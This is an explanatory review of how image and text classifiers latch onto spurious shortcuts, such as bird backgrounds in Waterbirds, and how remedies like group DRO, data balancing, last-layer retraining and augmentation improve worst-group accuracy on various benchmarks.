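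If λ is small enough (it must shrink faster than 1/log d, where d is the number of inputs), the network approaches 100% accuracy on the majority and 0% on the minority after about as many examples as it would have needed to learn the core feature without the shortcut. The network saw new examples at every step, so it couldn't have been memorising them. When the minority is tiny and training is limited, a shortcut can therefore cause this failure without memorisation, which qualifies Bayat and colleagues' conclusion.

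For a larger minority, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron, but no full proof. In the simulations, the network eventually learned the core feature but also kept the shortcut. In the calculation, the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority fraction. This rate is 0.28 for a 5% minority and 0.09 for a 1% minority, so making the minority five times smaller slows learning of the core feature about threefold.

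These simulations agree with earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024). The network took longer to learn the core feature when the spurious feature was simpler or agreed with the label more often. With an unlimited supply of examples, it eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the spurious feature agreed with the label 99% of the time. Separate sets of neurons learned the two features, and the spurious set remained afterwards.

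### The core feature is often already there

Standard models that fail on waterbirds in forests can still recognise the birds, but the background often has more influence on their predictions. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. A standard model with a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images scored 93.7% on the grey ones, close to the 95.5% of a model trained only on grey images. Even a model that had seen no minority images went from 38.4% to 94%.

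If so, changing the weights should be enough. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, kept each trained network as it was and refitted only its final layer, using held-out data with equal numbers from each group. They did the same with networks trained by group DRO (with early stopping). The table gives worst-group accuracies:

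| Dataset | Standard, before | Standard, after | Group DRO, before | Group DRO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 91.1% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Satellite images | 31.4% | 41.6% | 33.1% | 42.5% |

Before the last layer is refit, group DRO is 22 points ahead of standard training on Waterbirds and 47 points ahead on CelebA. Afterwards, the two methods are within two points of each other on every dataset. Group DRO's features were therefore hardly better, and most of its advantage must have come from how its last layer weighted them. The 2020 experiment on model size also fits this, at least for Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues trained only a classifier on top of a fixed pretrained backbone for that dataset, so the damage cannot have come from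 poor feature learning.

However, Waterbirds is weak evidence that *standard training* learns the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% by refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds but had already learned good bird features from ImageNet. MultiNLI is stronger evidence, because a language model with a refitted last layer scored 37.4% if it had not first been trained on the task and 73.8% if it had.

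Kirichenko and colleagues also found the effect in networks without pretraining. In their images, a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half was the shortcut, and a harder picture in the bottom half was the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a refitted layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. When the digit always matched, the original network scored 0% on its worst group. Refitting still worked if the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not if it showed cars and trucks. So simplicity bias can keep a network from learning a core feature well enough for refitting to recover it, but this seems to require a perfect correlation and a large difference in difficulty.

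In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that refitting on better-balanced data brought large gains, while refitting on unseen data with the same group proportions as the training set brought no improvement. They had first suspected that refitting helps because it uses unseen data. Long training can squeeze the features of all training images in a class towards a single point, which the majority would dominate, and unseen images would escape this. But they found no such collapse over the usual length of training on four benchmarks.

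This result also suggests that memorisation only partly explains the original failure. A last layer fitted to held-out images, which the network cannot have memorised, still relies too much on the background if the groups are imbalanced. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that using a spurious feature can improve performance on test data with the same mix as the training data, so this reliance may even help reduce the average loss. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, refitting on balanced data worked mainly by reducing the weights on the neurons that had learned the spurious feature.

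### When reweighting is not enough

A new last layer can only use features that the network has already learned. Yang and colleagues found that rebalancing the classifier alone raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was spurious correlation, and by 0.0 points where it was attribute imbalance. If an attribute is rare, the network may not have learned the features needed to classify examples that have it.

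The satellite images are an example. The groups are world regions, and only 2% of the training images show Africa. Learning what buildings and land use look like in the rarer regions does little to reduce the training loss, so the problem is not that region is a misleading cue the classifier should ignore. Worst-group accuracy was only 41.6% after refitting, and some of the gain probably came from adapting to the date of the images, since the validation and test images were more recent than the training images.

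*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that networks can do worse on one group because its examples are more complex for the network to learn, even when the groups are equal in size and the data contain no obvious shortcut.

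## How do the main remedies work?

A standard model often learns to recognise the bird but relies too much on the background. Group DRO changes the loss, balancing changes how much each group counts, and last-layer retraining refits the classifier after ordinary training. Augmentation adds altered images in which the background no longer correlates with the label. Nearly all of these remedies need group labels, whereas some other methods guess the groups. Some kinds of balancing need only class labels.

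### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L_g is the average training loss on group g. An obvious way to minimise this is to find the worst group at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight q_g and changes the weights gradually. With batches of examples, each step goes like this:

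1. Measure the current loss L_g on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η_q L_g), where η_q is a small step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Change the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces Σ_g q_g L_g.

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups start with equal weights and have the made-up losses below. The step size is 0.01, as in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026).

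| Group | Loss | Starting weight | Multiplier | Weight after 1 step | Weight after 100 steps at the same losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 25% | 1.0010 | 24.9% | 12.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.6 | 25% | 1.0060 | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 25% | 1.0151 | 25.2% | 51.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.2 | 25% | 1.0020 | 24.9% | 14.2% |

One step hardly changes the weights, but the effect compounds. If the losses stayed the same for 500 steps, waterbirds on land would have 98.7% of the weight, and the weighted sum would nearly equal the worst group's loss. In practice, a group's loss falls as its weight grows, and weight then moves to whichever group now has the highest loss. Even at the start, waterbirds on land have 25% of the weight, compared with 1.2% in standard training.

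Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The algorithm adds less than 5% to training time.

Fixed weights are simpler than group DRO, and with convex losses some set of them gives the same solution. However, finding that set requires solving the group DRO problem. Without convexity, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

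"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" compares group DRO with sampling equally often from every group, which on average has the same effect as weighting each group by the inverse of its size. Equal sampling had a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The difference was much larger on MultiNLI (64.8% against 77.7%), where equal sampling did slightly worse than standard training (66.4%), apparently because it put too much emphasis on the rarest group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can correct for this during training, because a group loses weight once its loss falls below the others'.

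### Why group DRO needs regularisation

The scores above come from models with carefully tuned regularisation, meaning anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. With default settings, a large network reaches almost zero loss on every training example. The worst group's training loss is then almost zero too, so group DRO has nothing left to improve. The table gives its worst-group test accuracy:

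| Settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, the default score is the same as standard training's. On Waterbirds, it is 17 points higher than standard training's 60.0%, even though both models fit the training set perfectly. Zero training loss can't explain that difference. Perhaps the group weights influenced which features the network learned early in training.

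A strong regularization penalty or early stopping did not fix standard training, because the remaining training errors fell on the small groups. Group DRO prevents this. With the strong penalty, its worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training set was still 97.5%. With early stopping, its average test accuracy was at most about three points lower than that of standard training. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help, and only early stopping worked.

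Even with the penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group but by only 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a correction for group size n_g, and minimised

max over g of [L_g + C/√n_g],

where C is a constant chosen on validation data. The best value on Waterbirds was 2, which gives these corrections:

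| Group | Training images | 2/√n_g |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.03 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.15 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.27 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.06 |

The correction doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so it affects training only through the group weights. Waterbirds on land are now treated as worse off than landbirds on land until their training loss is about 0.23 lower. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, though average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse. On CelebA, the gain was only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%. The smallest group there has 1,387 images, and the gap between training and test accuracy varied less across groups.

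Group DRO does not need exactly the right groups. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and double chin, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, about eight points less than with the correct attribute but more than twice the score of standard training with the same penalty.

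### Discarding, resampling and reweighting

There are three ways to balance a training set. With the Waterbirds groups, they work as follows:

- **Discarding** removes random examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. (Papers call it subsetting, subsampling or downsampling.)
- **Resampling** keeps every image but draws equally often from each group. In 4,795 draws, each waterbird on land comes up about 21 times on average, while most landbirds on land do not come up at all.
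- **Reweighting** draws the images as usual but multiplies the loss on small groups. Each waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

Resampling and reweighting are equivalent on average. Sagawa and colleagues note in their 2020 analysis that older research on imbalanced data had found reweighting at least as good as discarding data. The opposite held for large networks that fit all their training data.

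Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) showed in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that discarding or reweighting training examples could match the best specialised methods of the time. Both approaches also trained faster and added no settings to tune.

However, discarding examples can remove most of the training data and hurt accuracy. On MultiNLI, balancing all six groups this way leaves 9,126 of 206,175 sentence pairs. Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 68.9% for this approach, compared with 77.7% for group DRO. On Waterbirds the gap is only about two points (89.1% against 91.4%), although discarding leaves just 224 images. The pretrained backbone already has good bird features, so a few images are probably enough to learn how to use them.

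Balancing the *classes* needs no group labels, yet it can help small groups. CelebA has 5.71 times as many non-blond training images as blond ones. Balancing the two classes lowers the ratio of non-blond to blond men from 48 to about 8, so a classifier can label a man blond on much weaker evidence from his hair.

Discarding, resampling and reweighting all produce the same class proportions, but LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that their results differ. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy under class-balanced resampling and reweighting fell during training until it was no better than without balancing, which did not happen with discarding.

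LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class, which on CelebA means blond men. Resampling shows the network each blond man almost six times as often as each non-blond person. The network can memorise these 1,387 photographs, and once it has, they have little further effect on training. This is consistent with the earlier result that extra weight stops mattering once a linear model can fit every example.

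The collapse depends partly on how long the model is trained. LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual and did not stop early. They acknowledge that well-tuned early stopping seems to prevent the collapse, and that Idrissi and colleagues got good results from resampling after extensive tuning. But that tuning used group labels, which practitioners who balance only the classes may not have.

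Balancing the groups themselves doesn't solve the problem either. In a master's thesis, *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, Zhang (2025) found the same collapse with group-balanced resampling and reweighting on CelebA and CivilComments, and with reweighting on MultiNLI.

Discarding has a different weakness, which is that it can shrink a small group within the larger class. In Waterbirds, the larger class is landbirds, and only 184 of them are on water. Balancing the classes discards about 70% of all landbirds, which leaves only about 56 on water. In CelebA, the larger class is almost evenly split between men and women, so discarding does little harm, and blond men rise from 0.9% to 2.9% of the data.

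| | Before discarding | After discarding |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 1,057 |
| Waterbirds: landbirds on water | 184 | about 56 |
| CelebA: non-blond women | 71,629 | about 12,550 |
| CelebA: non-blond men | 66,874 | about 11,717 |
| CelebA: blond men | 1,387 | 1,387 |

LaBonte and colleagues propose discarding part of the larger class, for example until it is twice the size of the smaller one, and then resampling to balance the two. On Waterbirds, a 2:1 ratio keeps about 111 landbirds on water, and each waterbird is sampled twice as often as each landbird, instead of 3.3 times as often with resampling alone.

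The mixture was the best of the class-balancing methods tested on Waterbirds (81.1%) and on CivilComments (77.6%, with a 3:1 ratio). On CelebA, plain discarding was best, at 74.1%. The mixture beat resampling on Waterbirds by only 1.2 points, averaged over three runs, which is weak evidence in its favor. There is much stronger evidence that balancing methods can fail in opposite ways on different datasets, and the group sizes explain these failures well.

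### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting (DFR), leaves the first round of training alone. Kirichenko and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Throw away its final layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep all examples of the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others.
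4. Compute the network's features for these examples, and fit a new linear classifier to them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random choices, and average the weights.

Held-out data work better than reused training data. Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set, whose smallest group has 133 images on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA. Each fit draws equally from the four groups, so it uses only 532 or 728 images, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features for each image. To avoid overfitting, they add an ℓ1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values), which sets many weights to exactly zero. They tune only the strength of this penalty, by fitting on one half of the validation set and scoring on the other, and then refit on the whole set.

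Refitting one linear layer is cheap. Even with 1.2 million images, it took minutes on a single graphics processor once the features had been computed. Kirichenko and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Discarding to balance groups | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | – |
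| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The comparison between last-layer retraining and group DRO is uneven. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, which takes a lot of extra labeling. But last-layer retraining fits parameters to the validation images, while group DRO uses them only to choose settings. On Waterbirds, this more than triples the number of waterbirds on land that last-layer retraining can learn from.

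Kirichenko and colleagues reply that nearly every method already needs group labels on the validation set for tuning, and that anyone who has them should use them to find a better model. This is sensible advice for someone building a classifier, but it doesn't settle which training method is better, because a fair test would let group DRO train on the validation images too.

Last-layer retraining has a particular advantage on Waterbirds because the validation set is much better balanced than the training set. Hill and colleagues point out that Waterbirds is the only one of the four benchmarks with such a difference. They use it to explain why, in an earlier experiment, retraining the last layer on *class-balanced* data had seemed to improve worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without group labels. That experiment had used half the validation set instead of images held out from the training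 set. CelebA's validation set has about the same proportions as its training set, and last-layer retraining scored slightly below group DRO there.

Last-layer retraining can also recover some of the accuracy lost to poor class balancing. Hill and colleagues trained a network on CelebA with class reweighting, and its worst-group accuracy was very poor. Refitting the last layer on class-balanced data brought that accuracy to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's. The reweighting therefore seems to have mainly harmed how the last layer used the features, while the features remained reasonably good.

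### Mixing training images

The methods so far reuse the original images. Augmentation makes new ones. In mixup, a common form of augmentation, a program blends two random training examples and their labels:

x_mix = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j

y_mix = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a waterbird image and a landbird image are blended into one image with the label "70% waterbird, 30% landbird". If most waterbirds are on water, however, the blended background still predicts the blended label, so the model can still learn the shortcut.

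LISA, a method from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, restricts which pairs the program may blend. It uses two kinds:

- *Same label, different attribute.* Blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land gives a mixed background, but the label is still 100% waterbird. The background therefore says nothing about the label.
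- *Same attribute, different label.* Blending a waterbird on land with a landbird on land gives a mixed label on a land background. Only the birds can indicate the proportions.

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the program chose between the two kinds of pairs with equal probability. For CivilComments, which has eight demographic attributes, Yao and colleagues used only pairs with the same label. For text, they blended the language model's internal representations instead of pixels.

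The pairing rule also rebalances the data. A waterbird on water can only have a same-label partner from the 56 waterbirds on land, so those few images appear far more often than usual. To find out how much the choice of pairs mattered, Yao and colleagues compared LISA with plain mixup, with and without extra weight on small groups:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
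| Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| Plain mixup | 56.2% | 46.4% |
| Extra weight on small groups | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| Plain mixup with extra weight | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 89.3% |

Plain mixup did not help. Combining it with reweighting closed most of the gap to LISA, leaving 3.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.3 on CelebA. Most of LISA's advantage over plain mixup may therefore come from rebalancing, and a smaller part from choosing which pairs of examples to mix.

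Yao and colleagues also prove that, in a simple model with normally distributed features, LISA has a lower worst-group error than standard training or plain mixup if the spurious correlation is strong and there are enough data. Plain mixup did better than LISA in their tests on datasets without spurious correlations.

### Regenerating the background

Image generators can now replace a photo's background altogether. Yadav and colleagues use an object detector to find the bird and a segmentation model to trace its outline. The image generator FLUX.1-Fill then paints a new scene around the bird from a written description. They make four new versions of each training image, showing an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. They paste the original bird back with softened edges and drop any version in which the detector can no longer find the bird.

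Two of the four scenes are on land. If each version counts under its new background, the number of waterbirds on land rises from 56 to roughly 2,200. The images still show the same thousand or so birds, so they add new backgrounds but no new species, poses or lighting on the bird.

Yadav and colleagues first use these images for contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar features to two versions of the same bird and different features to versions of different birds. The two matching versions have different backgrounds, so features that depend on the background make this task harder. After this step, they train the classifier for two passes through the data with equal group weights, followed by four passes of group DRO.

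The full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.5% on Waterbirds, averaged over three runs. They also tested what happened without each of its parts:

| Version | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|
| Full method | 92.5% |
| Without contrastive learning | 89.6% |
| Without the two passes at equal group weights | 87.7% |
| Without lower learning rates for the earlier layers | 85.8% |
| Standard training, original images | 70.8% |

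The generated images did not help by themselves. Without contrastive learning, the method scored 89.6%, compared with the 91.6% that Yadav and colleagues list for ordinary group DRO on the original images. Ordinary training choices, such as the learning rates, mattered more than the contrastive step. Even with some 19,000 generated images, the full method is only 0.2 points ahead of last-layer retraining, which is listed at 92.3% in the same table. That difference is about one image in the test group of 642 waterbirds on land.

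It did much better on MetaShift, a set of natural photographs of cats and dogs, scoring 81.7% against 67.1% for group DRO and 72.8% for last-layer retraining. The test photographs in this version of MetaShift show a kind of background that is absent from training. Generated scenes are more likely to help there, because reweighting the original photographs cannot add new backgrounds.

### Penalising spurious features directly

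Some newer methods build the distinction between core and spurious features into the loss. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents one example, SCER, which computes the average features of each group during training. The difference between the averages for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land gives a spurious direction, since only the background has changed. The difference between waterbirds on land and landbirds on land gives a core direction. With more than one such pair, SCER averages the differences.

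The loss then has three parts:

L_total = L_worst + λ_s S − λ_c K.

L_worst is the worst group's classification loss, as in group DRO. S is how strongly the final layer relies on the spurious direction multiplied by how far apart the groups are in that direction. K is the same product for the core direction. λ_s and λ_c set the weights of S and K. Because S and K depend on the features as well as the final layer, SCER can change the features the network learns, which last-layer retraining cannot do.

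Park and colleagues derive this loss from a formula for the worst-group error in an idealised model. In the usual case, where the rare groups do worst, it is

error = Φ(½S − ½K),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If S = 1 and K = 3, the error is Φ(−1), or about 16%. Removing all reliance on the spurious direction lowers it to Φ(−1.5), or about 7%. Strengthening the core direction from 3 to 4 has exactly the same effect, so the formula gives a reason to do both.

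SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. Whether it improves on group DRO on Waterbirds depends on which published figure is used for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4%, slightly above SCER's result, while Park and colleagues list 78.6%, which they took from Yang and colleagues' comparative study. The CelebA result is more convincing, since it is about 2.5 points above both published figures for group DRO, including the 89.0% that Park and colleagues took from the same study.

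There may be little left to gain on Waterbirds. Group DRO, last-layer retraining, regenerated backgrounds and SCER all have published scores between 91% and 93%. Because of the mislabelled landbirds in the test set, a model that identified every bird correctly would probably score only about 93% on "waterbirds on land". A model can score higher by learning the labelling mistakes, which also occur in the training set, but that would not make it better at recognising waterbirds.

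## What do benchmarks made from natural or generated photographs add?

Waterbirds has two classes, one shortcut, and images made by pasting birds onto backgrounds. Later benchmarks change at least one of these features. MetaShift, NICO++ and SpuCoAnimals use ordinary photographs, and Spawrious uses generated images. UrbanCars keeps the pasting but adds a second shortcut. SpuriVerse has no training set of its own and tests large models that answer questions about images.

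### Photographs sorted by context

A benchmark of natural photographs needs some record of what surrounds each animal or object. *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) takes this record from Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs whose annotators listed the objects in each scene. Each class has one subset for every other tag, such as cats with a sink, cats with a fence or cats outdoors. Liang and Zou dropped the smallest subsets, leaving 12,868 across 410 classes.

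They also estimated how different two subsets are, starting from their overlap,

|X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|),

where |X| is the number of images in subset X. Cats with a sink and cats with a faucet overlap a lot, because many photographs show both. The overlaps link the subsets of a class into a network, and the distance between two subsets depends on how closely the network connects them.

In one experiment, the cats in the training set were on sofas and beds, and the test set contained only dogs photographed with shelves. Liang and Zou changed which dogs the model saw in training:

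| Dogs in the training set | Distance from the test dogs | Test accuracy, standard training |
|---|---|---|
| With cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| With bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| With benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| With boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

The cats, the test photographs and the size of the training set (400 images) stayed the same. After training on dogs with boats, the model classified three-quarters of the test dogs as cats, which is much worse than guessing. It had evidently learned to treat indoor surroundings as a sign of a cat.

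Dogs with shelves are an unseen group, so this is not subpopulation shift in the strict sense. A second experiment is. Most training cats were indoors and most training dogs outdoors, and Liang and Zou varied the share of the 1,700 images that went against this pattern. They compared five methods, and the table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Images against the pattern | Standard training | Group DRO | Best of the five methods |
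|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 71.5% | 70.1% | 75.0% |
| 6% | 70.1% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| 1% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 62.5% |

The balanced test set has 576 images, or 144 per group, so standard training and group DRO differ by two images in every row. The largest gap, 6.3 points in the last row, is only nine images. Liang and Zou mention in an appendix that the software drew extra examples from the rarer contexts even in "standard" training, which made the baseline stronger than usual.

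Both experiments have successors called MetaShift, so the name alone doesn't identify which one a paper uses. The indoor-outdoor version in *Change is Hard* has a weaker correlation than the original. Its normalised mutual information is 0.13, which means about 29% of images go against the pattern if both classes and both settings are equally common. If 12% did, the normalised mutual information would be about 0.47.

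Liang and Zou also recorded how each training step changed the loss on each subset. Training on indoor cats made the model worse at indoor dogs, and vice versa. But indoor dogs, such as dogs on sheets, helped the model most with dogs photographed beside other animals, mostly outdoors, while outdoor dogs beside trucks helped less. This fits the idea behind most remedies, that a model learns more about dogs from examples where the background misleads it.

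Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) built *NICO++* from search engine results instead of existing annotations. They searched for over 32,000 combinations of a category and a context, such as "dog sitting on grass", and downloaded more than a million images. Two annotators checked each image, and the dataset contains the 232,400 on which they agreed. It covers 80 categories of animals, plants, vehicles and other objects. Ten contexts, including grass and water, apply to every category, and each category has ten more of its own. Most of the shared contexts have at least 200 images per category, and most of the category-specific ones have at least 50.

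The correlations in NICO++ were not deliberately built in, but exist because some objects are easier to find in some contexts than in others. The version in *Change is Hard* has 60 categories in six of the shared contexts, which makes 360 groups, some with no training images. It is far more varied than Waterbirds, but a search for "dog on grass" probably returns pictures in which the grass is easier to see than in an average photograph of a dog.

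Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should change the images a lot between training and test but keep the labelling rule as constant as possible. If the same picture could be labelled "cup" in one context and "bowl" in another, no model could learn the right answer from the training data, and the scores would mostly reflect luck.

### Ordinary photographs with their backgrounds replaced

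Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, studied how much classifiers rely on backgrounds when nobody has deliberately correlated background with class. They combined ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, insect and vehicle, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9, with 5,045 training and 450 test images per class. They cut the objects out of the test images and made several altered copies of the test set.

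The two most useful copies both put each object on a background from another photograph. In one copy, that photograph shows the same class, so an insect might appear on another insect's leaf. In the other, the photograph's class is random. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two copies. Since both contain cut-out objects, any harm from cutting and pasting should largely cancel out. The Waterbirds test set has no control for this harm.

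The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues looked into whether ImageNet's larger size or finer classes explained the difference, and found no evidence for either. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, classified 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

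They also searched for the most harmful backgrounds. When an attacker could choose any background for each object, the model named the background's class instead of the object's for 87.5% of objects. Perhaps more strikingly, the single most misleading insect background made the model label 52% of other objects as insects.

Relying on the background may not always be a fault. For about 35% of the test images, the standard model classified the full photograph correctly but failed when the same object stood on a random background. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 points, but it did worse on the original photographs. A leaf is real evidence for an insect, unlike a bamboo forest in Waterbirds, which a program put behind the bird. Whether to call the leaf spurious depends on where people will use the classifier.

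Larger models did not reliably close the gap. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports a gap of 5.2 points for a standard ResNet-50. For a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, the gap was 10.4 points when only the last layer was trained on ImageNet and 4.4 points when the whole network was fine-tuned.

### Two shortcuts at once

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* introduced UrbanCars, which tests how a model behaves when two shortcuts are available. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks and vans. Each image has a vehicle in the centre, a city or country background, and a second object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The vehicles, backgrounds and objects come from three existing collections.

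In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, only one in 9.5%, and neither in 0.25%, or about 20 of 8,000 images. The validation and test sets have equal numbers of images in all eight groups.

Each gap below is accuracy on the training mixture minus accuracy on the test groups where one or both cues are misleading. A negative gap means the model did better on those groups. "Labels used" lists the cues for which the method had group labels, in both training and model selection.

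| Method | Labels used | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Both, for selection only | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Discarding to balance groups | Background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Discarding to balance groups | Object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

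With labels for only one cue, each method reduced reliance on that cue and increased reliance on the other. In the last row, the background gap is four times as large as with standard training. Worst-group accuracy would not show this, because the worst group is normally the one where both cues are misleading, and accuracy on that group improved in every row.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains why this can happen in an idealised linear classifier. Each cue, like the core feature, has a strength of log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), where ρ is how often it agrees with the label. A group's margin is the strength of the core feature, plus the strengths of the cues that point to the right answer, minus the strengths of those that point to the wrong one. The classifier is right if the margin is positive. Removing a cue takes its term out of the sum.

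In UrbanCars, both cues agree with the label 95% of the time, so each has a strength of 2.94. Suppose the car's shape alone gives the right answer 90% of the time, for a strength of 2.20. The margins are then:

| Group | Neither cue removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the object misleads | 2.20 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Only the background misleads | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
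| Both mislead | −3.69 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

When only the object is misleading, the background cancels it out and the prediction depends on the car. Without the background, the misleading object outweighs the car, and the classifier misclassifies a group it used to get right. The lowest margin still rises, from −3.69 to −0.75. Alavi proves that, in the model, removing another cue never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on particular groups.

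Alavi then tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a stock-photo watermark as a second cue. Randomising the background in training reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4%, and to 98.2% when Alavi also randomised the watermark. A real network's responses need not add up this neatly, but accuracy changed in the predicted directions.

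*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* proposes training a separate final layer for each kind of altered image, and another layer that estimates how much weight to give each of them. This method reduced the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points without labels for either shortcut. But it used the dataset's own masks to swap backgrounds and objects, so its designers had to know what both shortcuts were.

The same paper describes an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every validation image, the overall accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures, a common way to make networks rely on shape, slightly increased the watermark's boost to carton accuracy.

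### More classes, more groups and slower cues

In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023), Joshi, Xue and colleagues suspected that methods looked good partly because Waterbirds and CelebA have only two classes and four groups, so they built two larger datasets.

SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet photographs in four classes: landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs. In the training set, landbirds usually appear on land, waterbirds on water, small dogs indoors and big dogs outdoors. Each class has 10,000 training images with its usual background and 500 with the other. The test set has 500 images for each of the eight combinations of class and background.

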